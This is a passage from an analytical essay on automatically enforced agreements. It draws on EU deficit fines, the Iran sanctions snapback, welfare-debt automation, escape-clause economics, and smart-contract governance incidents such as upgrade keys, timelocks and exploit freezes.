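By 2024 the EU had never collected a fine for an excessive deficit. It had fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018, but for misreported statistics. Hungary, which is outside the euro, came closer to being penalized for its deficit. In March 2012 ministers voted to suspend €495 million of its EU development funds, but they lifted the suspension in June, before it took effect.

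In 2024 the EU cut the standard fine to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, partly because a smaller fine might be easier to use. The rules may have had an effect even without fines, because governments may have complied to avoid them. But Spain and Portugal had already been found in breach, so deterrence cannot explain why they paid nothing.

### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied a similar idea to the UN Security Council. Its five permanent members, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, can each veto a resolution. Under the deal, the Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran later broke those limits, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions.

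The negotiators avoided this problem by changing what the Council would vote on. Under Resolution 2231, any state that took part in the deal could report a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned, a procedure that became known as the snapback. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the penalty, so a single accuser with a veto, such as Britain or France, could make sure the sanctions came back.

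The United States was the first to try to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020, two years after it left the nuclear deal. Most Security Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could no longer do this. The American government declared the sanctions restored anyway, but hardly any other country acted on this, and the next administration withdrew the claim in 2021. The Security Council resolution behind the deal had no judge to decide who counted as a participant, so each country could decide for itself.

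Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran held more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. It had also restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three countries offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not agree. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

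Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. They argued that the three European countries had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were clear. In October, the objecting governments also declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and that the Council's role was over.

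The UN sanctions on Iran returned automatically in law, but each government still had to enforce them. The EU and Britain brought their own sanctions back within days, and Turkey froze assets linked to Iran's nuclear programme. Russia and China said they would not apply the UN measures, and they contested the revival of the UN bodies meant to monitor them. The penalty did not bring Iran back into compliance. In November 2025, Iran ended an inspection arrangement it had made with the International Atomic Energy Agency only two months earlier.

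### Who was bound?

| Case | Who faced the penalty | Who could change or stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Benefit claimants | Ministers, and eventually the courts | The government collected unlawful debts for over four years |
| **MiDAS** | Unemployed people | The state agency, and eventually the courts | The state took money first and corrected most findings later |
| **US budget limits** | Programmes funded by Congress | Congress and the president | The cuts took effect, then Congress reversed them |
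| **EU deficit fines** | Member governments | The Commission and other governments | No country had paid by 2024 |
| **Iran snapback** | Iran | A Security Council majority, if no permanent member used its veto | The sanctions returned, but some states ignored them |

Automatic penalties have generally been harder to escape for those who could not change the rules. Claimants in Australia and Michigan had no say in the rules and paid at once, while Congress and the EU's governments could rewrite theirs or avoid applying them. Iran had no vote on the Security Council and could not stop the sanctions from returning. Ethereum's users could change their system's rules, and were able to undo the theft of 2016.

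But being able to change a rule is a matter of degree. In 2013 the parties in Congress could not agree on how to avoid the cuts, and they needed several years to undo most of the damage. Russia and China are among the most powerful states in the world, yet they could not gather the votes to stop the snapback. Their power did let them refuse to apply the restored sanctions afterwards. Claimants had some power too, and eventually won in court, but only after they had paid.

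Who gains from a penalty may matter as much as who writes the rules. The Australian government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so it had a financial reason not to look for errors. European finance ministers gained little from fining Spain and knew that their own countries might need leniency one day. In the air-defence treaty, a state that had forfeited its bond would need its rival's consent to get it back, and the rival would not be sympathetic. A penalty between two rivals could therefore be much firmer than one that a group of governments imposes on its own members.

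### What the automation changed

Only Robodebt and MiDAS relied on computers to make accusations. The other penalties were automatic in the legal sense that they were supposed to take effect unless somebody made a new decision. They help show how people respond to automatic penalties, but provide little evidence of how well an AI would judge a breach.

In Australia and Michigan, automation mainly added scale and removed checks. A few officials could never have examined hundreds of thousands of people's earnings by hand, but a caseworker might have noticed that someone had lost a job halfway through the year. The inquiry described Robodebt's software as extremely rigid and unable to depart from its set rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A modern AI system, by contrast, could ask for payslips and understand the answer.

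However, people chose to have Robodebt average income, make claimants disprove their debts and collect money while appeals were pending. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that the government also kept the scheme going for almost three years after it came under heavy public criticism. More capable software would not have changed those choices, and it might have made the scheme harder to challenge by writing each claimant a convincing explanation of a debt that did not exist.

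These few cases cannot show how often automatic penalties fail. Robodebt and MiDAS became famous because they went badly wrong, while millions of speed-camera fines attract little attention. The budget rules and the snapback are well known partly because governments fought over them. A fair test would choose automatic penalties without regard to how they turned out and compare them with similar penalties that officials imposed case by case.

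The cases also don't include a penalty that a powerful government could not escape, which is the situation that matters most for a treaty between rivals. In all five, a powerful government that disliked a penalty could change the rule, decline to apply it or refuse to take part. A bond held beyond both states' reach would remove those options. That would have made it harder for Congress and the EU to escape, but it would also prevent ministers from stopping another Robodebt once they discovered it.

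## How much room for revision can an agreement keep and still bind?

An agreement can leave room for revision and still bind if a party loses more by leaving than it would gain in ordinary times, but less than it would lose by staying in a real emergency. A promise that its maker can revise at will binds nobody, because others expect the maker to drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. If nobody can revise it, though, the promise still applies when keeping it harms everyone. Most treaties contain a way out, and its design matters more under automatic enforcement because a government can no longer refuse to comply and live with the consequences.

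### Why keeping every option open can backfire

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that chooses the best action each time can do worse than one that follows a rule, even when it is well informed and everyone agrees on its goals. This is because people act today on what they expect the government to do later, and a government that always does what is best at the moment is easy to predict.

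Suppose it is best if nobody builds on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with dams. If the government announces that it will never build dams, nobody will believe it, because everyone can see that it will build them once there are houses to protect. So people build houses, and the government pays for the dams.

Kydland and Prescott found the same problem in inflation policy. In their model, unemployment equals its natural rate plus λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation), where λ is a positive constant. A government can therefore reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. But people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment, which is worse than if the government had to keep prices stable.

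This happens even though the policymaker in the model considers the whole future at every step. People formed their expectations earlier, and nothing makes a later policymaker take into account how its choices affected those expectations. In the air-defence example, State B decides whether to keep relying on human officers partly by guessing what State A will do. If A can reconsider freely every round, B expects A to drop the rule for the extra 2 points, so B drops it too. A's freedom to reconsider then leaves A with 1 point a round instead of 3.

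This is an argument for rules, which can still have exceptions. An exception is easier to write for a condition that everyone can observe, such as a declared war, than for a need that only one party can see.

### When only one side knows how bad things are

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied that problem with a person who wants to restrict their own future spending. The person will divide a fixed sum between immediate spending, *c*, and saving, *k*. Some needs to spend will be real, but only the person will know how great they are. Looking ahead, they want to maximise θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the value of spending and saving, and θ is higher when the need to spend is greater. When the time comes, they will instead maximise θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*). A β below 1 means they are tempted to save too little.

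With only two possible levels of need, the answer depends on how β compares with the ratio of the lower level to the higher. If θ is either 0.8 or 1.2, that ratio is about 0.67. When β is at or below the ratio, the best plan allows no flexibility, because the person would claim the greater need every time. When β is above it, some flexibility is worth having, and when β is close enough to 1, the person can safely choose for themselves.

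When needs vary continuously, the best plan always treats everyone above some level of need alike, and under certain conditions it only requires a minimum amount of saving. Amador and colleagues give an intuitive reason for refusing further exceptions above that level. Someone who got extra money for claiming the greatest possible need would spend more than they would have wanted in advance, even if the need was real.

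The same reasoning applies to governments tempted to overspend, where it can justify a spending cap. For air defence, the equivalent would be a minimum review time for officers, with freedom to take longer but no exceptions for states that claim to be desperate. That would be harsh on a state under missile attack. But a treaty could include two things the model leaves out, a second party who could receive a payment and someone who could check whether the need was real.

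### An exit fee for the air-defence rule

An exit fee is a fixed payment that lets a party lawfully leave or suspend its obligation. Suppose that in one round in ten, a third country attacks State A with missiles so fast that A loses 12 points if it waits for an officer. State B faces the same risk, but the attacks never hit both states in the same round. A state avoids the loss if it suspends the rule that requires waiting.

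If the rule is rigid, a state under attack gets 3 − 12 = −9. Its average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−9) = 1.8. This is more than the 1 point it would get without an agreement. But if attacks came more often than one round in six, the states would do better not to sign. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, points out that states may refuse to commit when they expect changing circumstances to alter what they gain.

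If the states can drop the rule without penalty, neither waits for an attack to do so. Each gains by dropping it in any round without an attack, so both drop it and each gets a payoff of 1.

Now suppose a state can suspend the rule for one round by paying the other state 3 points. In a quiet round, suspending the rule earns 5 − 3 = 2 points and keeping it earns 3, so both states keep it. For a state under attack, suspending the rule still earns 2, but keeping it earns −9, so that state suspends it. Its rival keeps the rule and gets 0 from the round plus 3 from the fee, the same total as in a quiet round. Each state averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points per round.

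| Arrangement | State under attack | Other state in that round | Average for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | −9 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Free exit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exit fee of 3, paid to the other state | 2 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Exit fee of 3, paid to nobody | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Free exit, but only in proven emergencies | 5 | 0 | 2.9 |

The fee does as well on average as a perfect judge of emergencies, and no one has to prove an attack took place. With any fee between 2 and 14, a state would leave only in a real emergency, because it gains 2 extra points by leaving in a quiet round and 14 by leaving under attack. Only a fee of 3 exactly compensates the other state.

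Destroying the fee would deter excuses just as well but would waste 3 points each time. Waste is sometimes unavoidable when there is nobody to pay. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected Amador and colleagues by showing that a wasteful penalty can be part of the best plan even with two levels of need.

The calculation assumes that each round stands alone, that both states know all these numbers, and that a point of money makes up for a point of security. It also assumes the enforcer always collects the fee and the state returns to the rule afterwards. If an attack hit both states at once, both would leave, the fees would cancel out, and each would get 1 for that round.

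The expected penalty for a secret breach also has to exceed the fee for leaving openly. Otherwise, a state that could leave for 3 points would cheat instead. If the enforcer detects 90 per cent of breaches, the bond has to be above about 3.3 points, so the original bond of 2.5 would no longer be enough. Both the fee and the bond would have to be above 6 points if a crisis between the two states made a faster air defence worth 9.

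### Do costly exits make agreements last?

An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligations for a time without breaking or ending the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two governments that repeatedly choose their trade barriers. Domestic firms' pressure for protection varies from round to round, and each government knows only the pressure it faces. In each round, a government can cooperate, accept a penalty *k* to use the escape clause for that round, or cheat.

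A government cooperates when it would gain less than *k* by cheating, and pays *k* to escape when it would gain more. If *k* is too low, governments escape all the time and the agreement achieves little. If *k* is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner proved that there is always some escape clause that leaves both governments at least as well off as they would be without one. Such a clause needs no enforcer, because a government pays in order to keep its partner's cooperation. An international body only has to check that the government paid and tell the others.

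Without an enforcer, only the loss of future cooperation keeps the states in the air-defence example to the rule. An agreement with an exit fee then survives between much less patient states than a rigid one does. Under the rigid rule, an attacked state gains 14 points by dropping the rule and loses 0.8 in every later round, when it gets 1 instead of 1.8. It stays only if it values a point in the next round at 95 per cent or more of a point now. With the exit fee, it has to pay 3 points to preserve an agreement worth 1.9 more per round than having none, so 61 per cent is enough.

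An escape clause may also make an agreement easier to reach. Rosendorff and Milner cite a 1998 argument by Fearon that states bargain harder when they expect the terms to last, since a bad deal would hurt them for longer. An automatic enforcer could lead states to bargain even harder by making the terms more durable, and an escape clause would lower the stakes again.

Trade policy only partly supports charging a fee for escape. Under the main escape clause in GATT, the post-war trade agreement, a government that used it was expected to compensate its trading partners or face retaliation. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but that compensation and retaliation dwindled until they hardly mattered. Governments instead had to show that their situation met certain criteria, and other members could challenge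 the claim, as they did with the American steel tariffs of 2002. Some check on escape therefore seems to have been necessary, but it did not have to be a fee. Software could, however, collect a fee that diplomats would not have enforced.

### How much flexibility treaties contain

International law is more flexible than the idea of a binding treaty suggests. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports on 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from those registered with the United Nations between 1925 and 2004. Of these, 70 per cent let a party withdraw and 19 per cent have an escape clause. Only 13, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration.

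Most of these agreements also expire. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have an end date, according to Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*. States choose these dates deliberately, because the Vienna Convention presumes that parties cannot leave a treaty that has no clause on ending or withdrawal.

An end date can make a promise easier to believe. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. Both sides could accept quotas that lasted only a few years. Governments renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Cooperation lasted much longer than any set of terms, and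 a permanent quota might have failed at the start or collapsed once African output grew.

States do withdraw from treaties, but not often. Among 5,416 multilateral treaties, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, all from just 191 treaties (3.5 per cent). The usual notice period is six or twelve months, which gives the other parties time to prepare but would not help a state under missile attack.

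Security treaties tend to offer fewer ways out. More than half of those in a smaller sample that Helfer cites had no withdrawal clause, and Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on American and Soviet nuclear arms had no escape clause. The Geneva Conventions are harder to leave in wartime, because a state that withdraws during a war remains bound until the war ends. They were written for wartime, so a wartime exit would have defeated their purpose. The air-defence rule is meant to stop a software error from starting a war between States A and B. An exit for attacks by third countries is compatible with that purpose, but an exit for tension between A and B would remove the rule when it was most needed.

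These figures count clauses. They don't show that flexible treaties work better, because states may put exits into treaties they already expect to be fragile. But Koremenos found that end dates are more common where the future is more uncertain, as one would expect if governments chose them for good reasons.

### Who may change the terms?

An agreement might let one party leave on its own, all the parties revise the terms together, or an outsider revise the terms for them. Each of these powers affects promises differently.

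A party's promise is weaker if it can leave the agreement unilaterally, unless it would lose enough by leaving. Allowing revisions that both parties must approve does not weaken the promise. If State A needs State B's consent to change the rule, B can still rely on A's promise, because B will agree only to changes it prefers to the existing terms. This assumes that B consents freely, but a state that has become much stronger could threaten its rival into agreeing.

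Joint revision is also slow, and it lets the other side demand payment for its consent. If A were attacked, it would give up to 14 points for permission to suspend the rule, and B would need at least 3 to be no worse off, so they would have to negotiate the amount while the missiles were in the air. An exit fee sets the amount in advance, when neither side knows which of them will need to exit.

Threats are more vulnerable to joint revision. Suppose State A breaches the rule and forfeits its bond of 2.5 points to a neutral fund. Both states would then gain by cancelling the penalty and splitting the money. If they split it equally, A loses only 1.25 and ends up with 3.75, more than the 3 it would have got by complying. If the states can settle this way, the bond would have to be above 4 to deter a breach. Paying the forfeited bond to B removes the problem, since B then has no reason to accept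 less, but it also brings back B's incentive to frame A.

Promises to people outside the agreement have the same weakness. Suppose A and B promise a neighbour, State C, that humans will control any missiles they fire over its territory. If A and B later both prefer full automation, they can delete the promise together, and C cannot stop them. They can also cancel a joint threat to punish C for an attack. Once C has attacked, A and B may both prefer not to retaliate, and C can foresee this. Giving C a veto over changes to the terms that protect it would make the promise credible, but C could then demand payment for every later change. A veto would not make the threat credible, because C would agree to cancel it.

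An outsider, such as a court, could protect C and act when A and B are deadlocked. But each state's promise is then only as reliable as the outsider, and states sometimes reject changes they did not choose. According to Helfer, three Caribbean countries left human rights treaties or the jurisdiction of human rights bodies in the late 1990s, after those bodies had interpreted the treaties in a way that in effect abolished the death penalty there. If enforcement had been automatic and the countries had had no way to leave, they would have been stuck with terms their governments had never accepted.

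### Could AI tell a real emergency from an excuse?

Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify how great a need was, the parties could write the exception into the contract, and commitment would no longer conflict with flexibility. AI might come closer to such verification than people can, because it could compare radar, satellite and launch data within the few minutes available during an attack.

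Easier verification should also lead to stricter agreements. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, analyse a well-informed agent who always wants to go further than its principal would like. If checking is easy enough, the best arrangement gives the agent freedom up to a threshold and requires proof beyond it. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe world trade rules in these terms. Governments can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must investigate and show harm to domestic industry before they exceed it. In 2007 actual tariffs were below the cap for 54 per cent of product lines. In their model, governments accept lower caps when proof is easier to provide, and rely more on proof where one country's choices do more harm to others. When a state drops the air-defence rule, its rival loses 3 points, so proof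 would be valuable here.

In the simple air-defence example, however, an AI verifier adds nothing. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of real attacks and a state can suspend the rule only with the verifier's approval. In one attack out of ten, the state has to wait for its officers and suffers the full damage. Even if nobody ever makes a false claim, the average is 2.79, slightly less than the 2.9 that the fee achieves without a verifier.

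Verification becomes valuable when a state can gain as much by suspending a rule on a false pretext as in a real emergency. Suppose State A is planning a surprise attack on B, and suspending the rule would gain it 15 points. A flat fee high enough to stop this would also stop a state that needs to suspend the rule to defend itself, which gains only 14. The treaty could let either state suspend the rule at once by giving up 20 points from its deposit, and return 17 if the verifier later confirms an attack by a third country. If the verifier is right nine times in ten, a state loses 18.3 points on average for a false claim and 4.7 for a true one. State A would then lose more than it gained, while a state defending itself would still benefit from suspending the rule. A mistake by the verifier would cost money instead of leaving a country undefended. This arrangement would still not deter a government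 that expected to win the war and take the deposit back.

The verifier would have less discretion in deciding whether missiles came from a third country, which is a matter of fact, than in judging whether the attack was serious enough to justify suspending the rule. Even on the factual question, a state with 17 points at stake might forge the evidence or provoke the attack. On the question of seriousness, the states would have handed their judgment to the verifier and to whoever trains and updates it.

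Governments have been reluctant to let others judge whether their reasons for leaving a treaty are good enough. Helfer notes that some arms control treaties require a state to explain why it is leaving, but generally let that state decide whether its reasons are sufficient. Two rivals could have an AI settle the facts and still judge for themselves whether those facts justify leaving, with a fee to make them think before deciding.

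## How can an automatically enforced agreement be changed, paused or ended?

People can change, pause or end an automatically enforced agreement if its designers gave somebody the power to do so. But anyone who steals the key that grants this power, or tricks its holder, may gain control of the agreement. Without such a power, people must persuade the operators of the underlying system to intervene, as Ethereum's users did in 2016. Financial services on blockchains have tried most of the possible arrangements over the past decade, and thieves have repeatedly attacked them.

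### Replacing the code

Nobody can edit a program once it is on Ethereum, so programmers use a workaround called a proxy. The proxy is a small program at a permanent address. It holds the money and passes every request to a second program, which contains the rules. To change the rules, someone with an upgrade key publishes a replacement for the second program and tells the proxy to use it. In the air-defence agreement, the states could replace a program that pays out after one breach report with one that needs two, while both bonds stay at the same address.

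But the new program can contain anything, including an instruction to send both bonds to whoever holds the key. A narrower key is safer. It might let its holder adjust the size of future bonds within limits, but not change the account that receives them. However, the holder of a narrow key cannot fix an error that its designers did not anticipate.

Few contracts have a program that can be replaced. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that upgradeable proxies made up about 3 per cent of 44 million contracts. Many proxies exist only to save money on publishing the same code repeatedly. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) classed about a third of the proxy uses it examined as upgradeable. Owners rarely replace the program even when they can. Of 32,186 proxies in *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024),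 only 583 had ever switched to a new program, although one had used 25 programs, the most of any proxy.

These studies count every contract equally, whether it is a forgotten experiment or an exchange holding billions, so the share of money that someone can reach with a key may be much higher than the share of contracts. The key can also pass to a new owner. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) identified 185 proxy-based contracts that different owners had upgraded at different times, so anyone who had trusted the original owner was by then relying on someone else.

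### How many holders should have to agree?

Designers usually divide the power to upgrade an agreement among *n* people, any *k* of whom can make a change. Raising *k* makes it harder for a few corrupt holders to take control of the agreement, but it also increases the risk that a few unreachable holders will prevent any change.

Suppose nine people hold keys. At any given time, each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, independently of the others. The chance that none is corrupt is 0.95⁹, or 63.0 per cent, and the chance that exactly one is corrupt is 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸, or 29.9 per cent. That leaves a 7.1 per cent chance that two or more are corrupt and could together take control of an agreement that needs two signatures. The same method gives the other figures.

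| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt holders can capture it | Chance that absences freeze it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 7% | Below 0.001% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.8% | Below 0.001% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | Below 0.001% | 5% |
| 8 of 9 | Below 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring five of nine holders to sign a change keeps both risks below 0.1 per cent. If corrupt holders also refuse to sign changes that everyone else wants, the chance of a freeze rises to about 0.6 per cent, assuming no holder is both corrupt and unreachable.

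The arithmetic depends heavily on the holders being independent. If all nine use the same signing device, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it, the risk of capture is at least 1 per cent, about 300 times the figure in the table. Five holders who live under the same government create a similar problem.

Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave keys to five people and required two of them to sign. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), people working for North Korea began meeting Drift's staff in autumn 2025, posing as a trading firm. They went to conferences, helped fix minor problems and deposited over $1 million of their own money. They then tricked two key holders into signing transactions that handed over control of the exchange. On 1 April 2026 they used those signatures to steal about $285 million. According to an analysis cited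 by The Hacker News (2026), they emptied the main vaults in ten seconds.

A single operation fooled both holders, and it didn't require either of them to be corrupt. Any treaty between rival states would attract intelligence services at least as patient as the attackers in this case.

### Delays before a change takes effect

Crowell & Moring recommend requiring a majority of signatures and a wait of one to three days before large transactions. Drift required neither, and it had recently switched to an arrangement with no delay. The analysis firm TRM Labs said this switch removed Drift's last line of defence.

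A timelock forces a delay between approving a change and putting it into effect. Once the key holders approve a change, the program publishes it and starts the waiting period. During that period, anyone can read the new code, and people with the right to object can cancel the change. If nobody cancels it, it takes effect when the period ends. The delay is useless if nobody is watching, or if those watching can neither cancel the change nor leave the agreement.

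Delays also hold up repairs. Compound, a lending service, let holders of its COMP token vote on changes. In September 2021 they approved an update by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September. The update contained an error that let some users claim far more COMP than the service owed them. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported founder Robert Leshner's explanation that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days.

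Within hours, members proposed a temporary shutdown. The proposal passed, but the proposer withdrew it because it would have broken other companies' services that relied on the payments. A narrower repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the error. By then users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 tokens and returned 163,000 of them, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Leshner had first estimated the worst case at 280,000 tokens.

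Compound delayed code changes to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*. Tally, a voting platform, suggested adding another route with a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold.

An attacker used an emergency voting procedure to steal from Beanstalk, a service that issued a digital currency. According to Halborn, a security firm, the procedure let two-thirds of the votes put a proposal into effect after 24 hours. The 24 hours began when someone submitted the proposal, not when voters approved it. In April 2022 the attacker submitted two malicious proposals and waited a day. They then took out a flash loan, which a borrower has to repay within the same transaction, and used the money to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes. They approved the proposals, emptied Beanstalk's fund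 and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

A higher approval threshold did not help, because the attacker could borrow as many votes as the rules required. Starting the waiting period after the vote would have given the members a day to react. Counting only votes held since before the proposal would have excluded the borrowed ones.

The timelock is also code and can contain mistakes. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a council of 12 people, any nine of whom can change core contracts immediately. Other changes to its core rules need a vote by token holders and a delay. In May 2026 the council learned that anyone could send a message that would stop the timelock from accepting approved changes. Token holders would then have been unable to change those rules until the council restored their ability to do so. According to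 the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), such a message would have had to wait in a seven-day queue, and the council blocked such messages less than three days after hearing of the flaw.

### Freezing money quickly and releasing it slowly

An emergency pause stops payments without changing the rules. Authorised signers issue a stop order, and the program pays no one until they lift it or it expires. This gives people time to investigate.

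A pause has to be fast to stop a thief. The security firm Blockaid studied 60 attacks and found that the thieves typically moved the money within 17 minutes, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026). Victims got back 0.8 per cent of the $1.18 billion they lost. Software could trigger a pause within seconds, but its false alarms would keep interrupting the agreement. Delaying every large payment by default would be safer, because a thief with a stolen key could not empty a deposit before anybody noticed.

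The validators who confirm transactions on the Sui blockchain had no pause prepared for a theft, so they improvised one in May 2025. Attackers took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, and moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before the validators blocked their accounts. The block froze the other $162 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*.

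The validators then voted on an upgrade that would move the money without the hackers' signatures. The Sui Foundation reported that validators representing 90.9 per cent of the stake supported it, and The Defiant put opposition at under 1 per cent. The upgrade let a named account act for the hackers in exactly two transactions. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and an auditing firm each held two, so any two of them could release the money.

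Arbitrum's council has a broader power. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million in an attack on a service called Kelp DAO, and some of it reached Arbitrum. The council rewrote a core contract so that it could send a transfer in the thieves' name, moved $71 million to an account that only a vote of token holders can unlock, and then restored the original code. Several people who replied to Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) praised the rescue but asked for published limits on the council's power, since nine people could move anybody's money the same way.

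The council used it again in October, after thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that TRM Labs called this the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The council acted within about a day and secured about $31 million, at the prices in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), or about 0.5 per cent of the loss.

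Returning that money takes much longer. Binance asked for it on 5 November, and the vote reached the required turnout on 2 December. Even if the proposal passes, the money can't move for at least 18 more days, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The difference makes sense because the council can undo a mistaken freeze but probably not a mistaken payment. In the air-defence agreement, a few holders could likewise be allowed to stop a bond from leaving its account, while sending it anywhere new would require many more signatures and a delay.

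### When nobody has a key

An agreement without keys avoids corrupt or gullible holders. If its code is wrong, though, only the operators of the underlying system can help.

The DAO, the target of the $50 million theft on Ethereum in June 2016, was an investment fund run entirely by a smart contract. Its rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about whether to adopt a fork, a change in the software that sets the network's rules. Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, in *To fork or not to fork*, that no single body, including the foundation, could decide. In July the users adopted the fork, which moved about 12 million ether, including coins that friendly hackers had taken for safekeeping, into a contract that paid back the investors. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 per cent of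 the network's computing power followed the new version.

Users who opposed the change did not have to adopt it, and they kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. A split like this would be awkward for a treaty, because each bond would then exist on both versions. A state that had gained from an error could insist that the uncorrected version was the real one. The network's users might also refuse to risk a split for the sake of two governments.

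AI makes unchangeable code riskier because it makes searching for errors cheap. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real attacks on smart contracts and tested AI agents on private copies of the blockchains from the time of each attack. The best scores were 37.5 per cent for finding the flaws, 43.7 per cent for exploiting them and 23.4 per cent for repairing them. The most successful attacker, an OpenAI coding agent running GPT-5.5, would have taken $57.4 million across 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case and under $500 in total.

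Each of these flaws had already led to a theft, so the models may have read about some of them in training. Newer models would probably do better. Repair may not always be the hardest part. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 120 flaws whose creators concluded that agents struggled more to find flaws than to fix them.

If somebody holds an upgrade key, defenders can use the same agents to find and repair errors before a thief finds them. Without a key, nobody can repair an error discovered after the start date, so the discovery helps only the attacker. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone finds a fatal flaw in a treaty's code. Over 20 years, the chance is 64 per cent. The states could lower it by having the best available agents check the code before they sign, but without an upgrade key they could not repair flaws that better agents found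 later.

### End dates and licences

A sunset clause is simple to automate. The program stores an end date, and unless both states have signed a renewal by then, it stops accepting reports of breaches and returns the deposits. Having to renew should make the states review the terms, though some renewals have involved a real review and others have been routine.

The coffee quotas changed at each renewal, for example, while Congress routinely extended the automatic cuts to mandatory spending.

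American surveillance law shows both patterns. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the others almost unchanged in 2010 and twice in 2011. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress extended them as part of a deal that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed in 2020, after the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal.

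The deadline mattered in 2015 because the public had learned something new and critics of the programme could use the date to bargain. This suggests that a treaty should require publication of the enforcer's record, including its false alarms and the gaps it filled, before each renewal. Otherwise the governments would have little to review.

An agreement can also reach its end date before a successor is ready. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in early 2021, days before it would have expired, without changing its terms. The treaty ended in February 2026 with no successor ready. The states in the air-defence agreement could reduce this risk by letting only the automatic enforcement expire. The rule would then continue as an ordinary treaty, with diplomats arguing over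 breaches.

A licence is a permit that the enforcer needs to keep working. Before each action, the enforcer checks that its licence is in date and has the right signatures. If the signers do nothing, the licence soon expires and the enforcer stops. This protects against an enforcer that has gone wrong in a way nobody can repair, because stopping it takes no new decision.

Short licences can lapse by accident. Suppose two states must renew a licence every month, each renewal needs signatures from two of the three key holders in each state, and each holder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time. If the holders can sign at only one moment each month, a renewal fails 5.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 49 per cent. Allowing a week for signing would remove most of that risk. A state could still withhold its signature to extract a concession, and monthly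 renewal would give it 12 chances a year to do so.

### Who should hold the keys between rivals?

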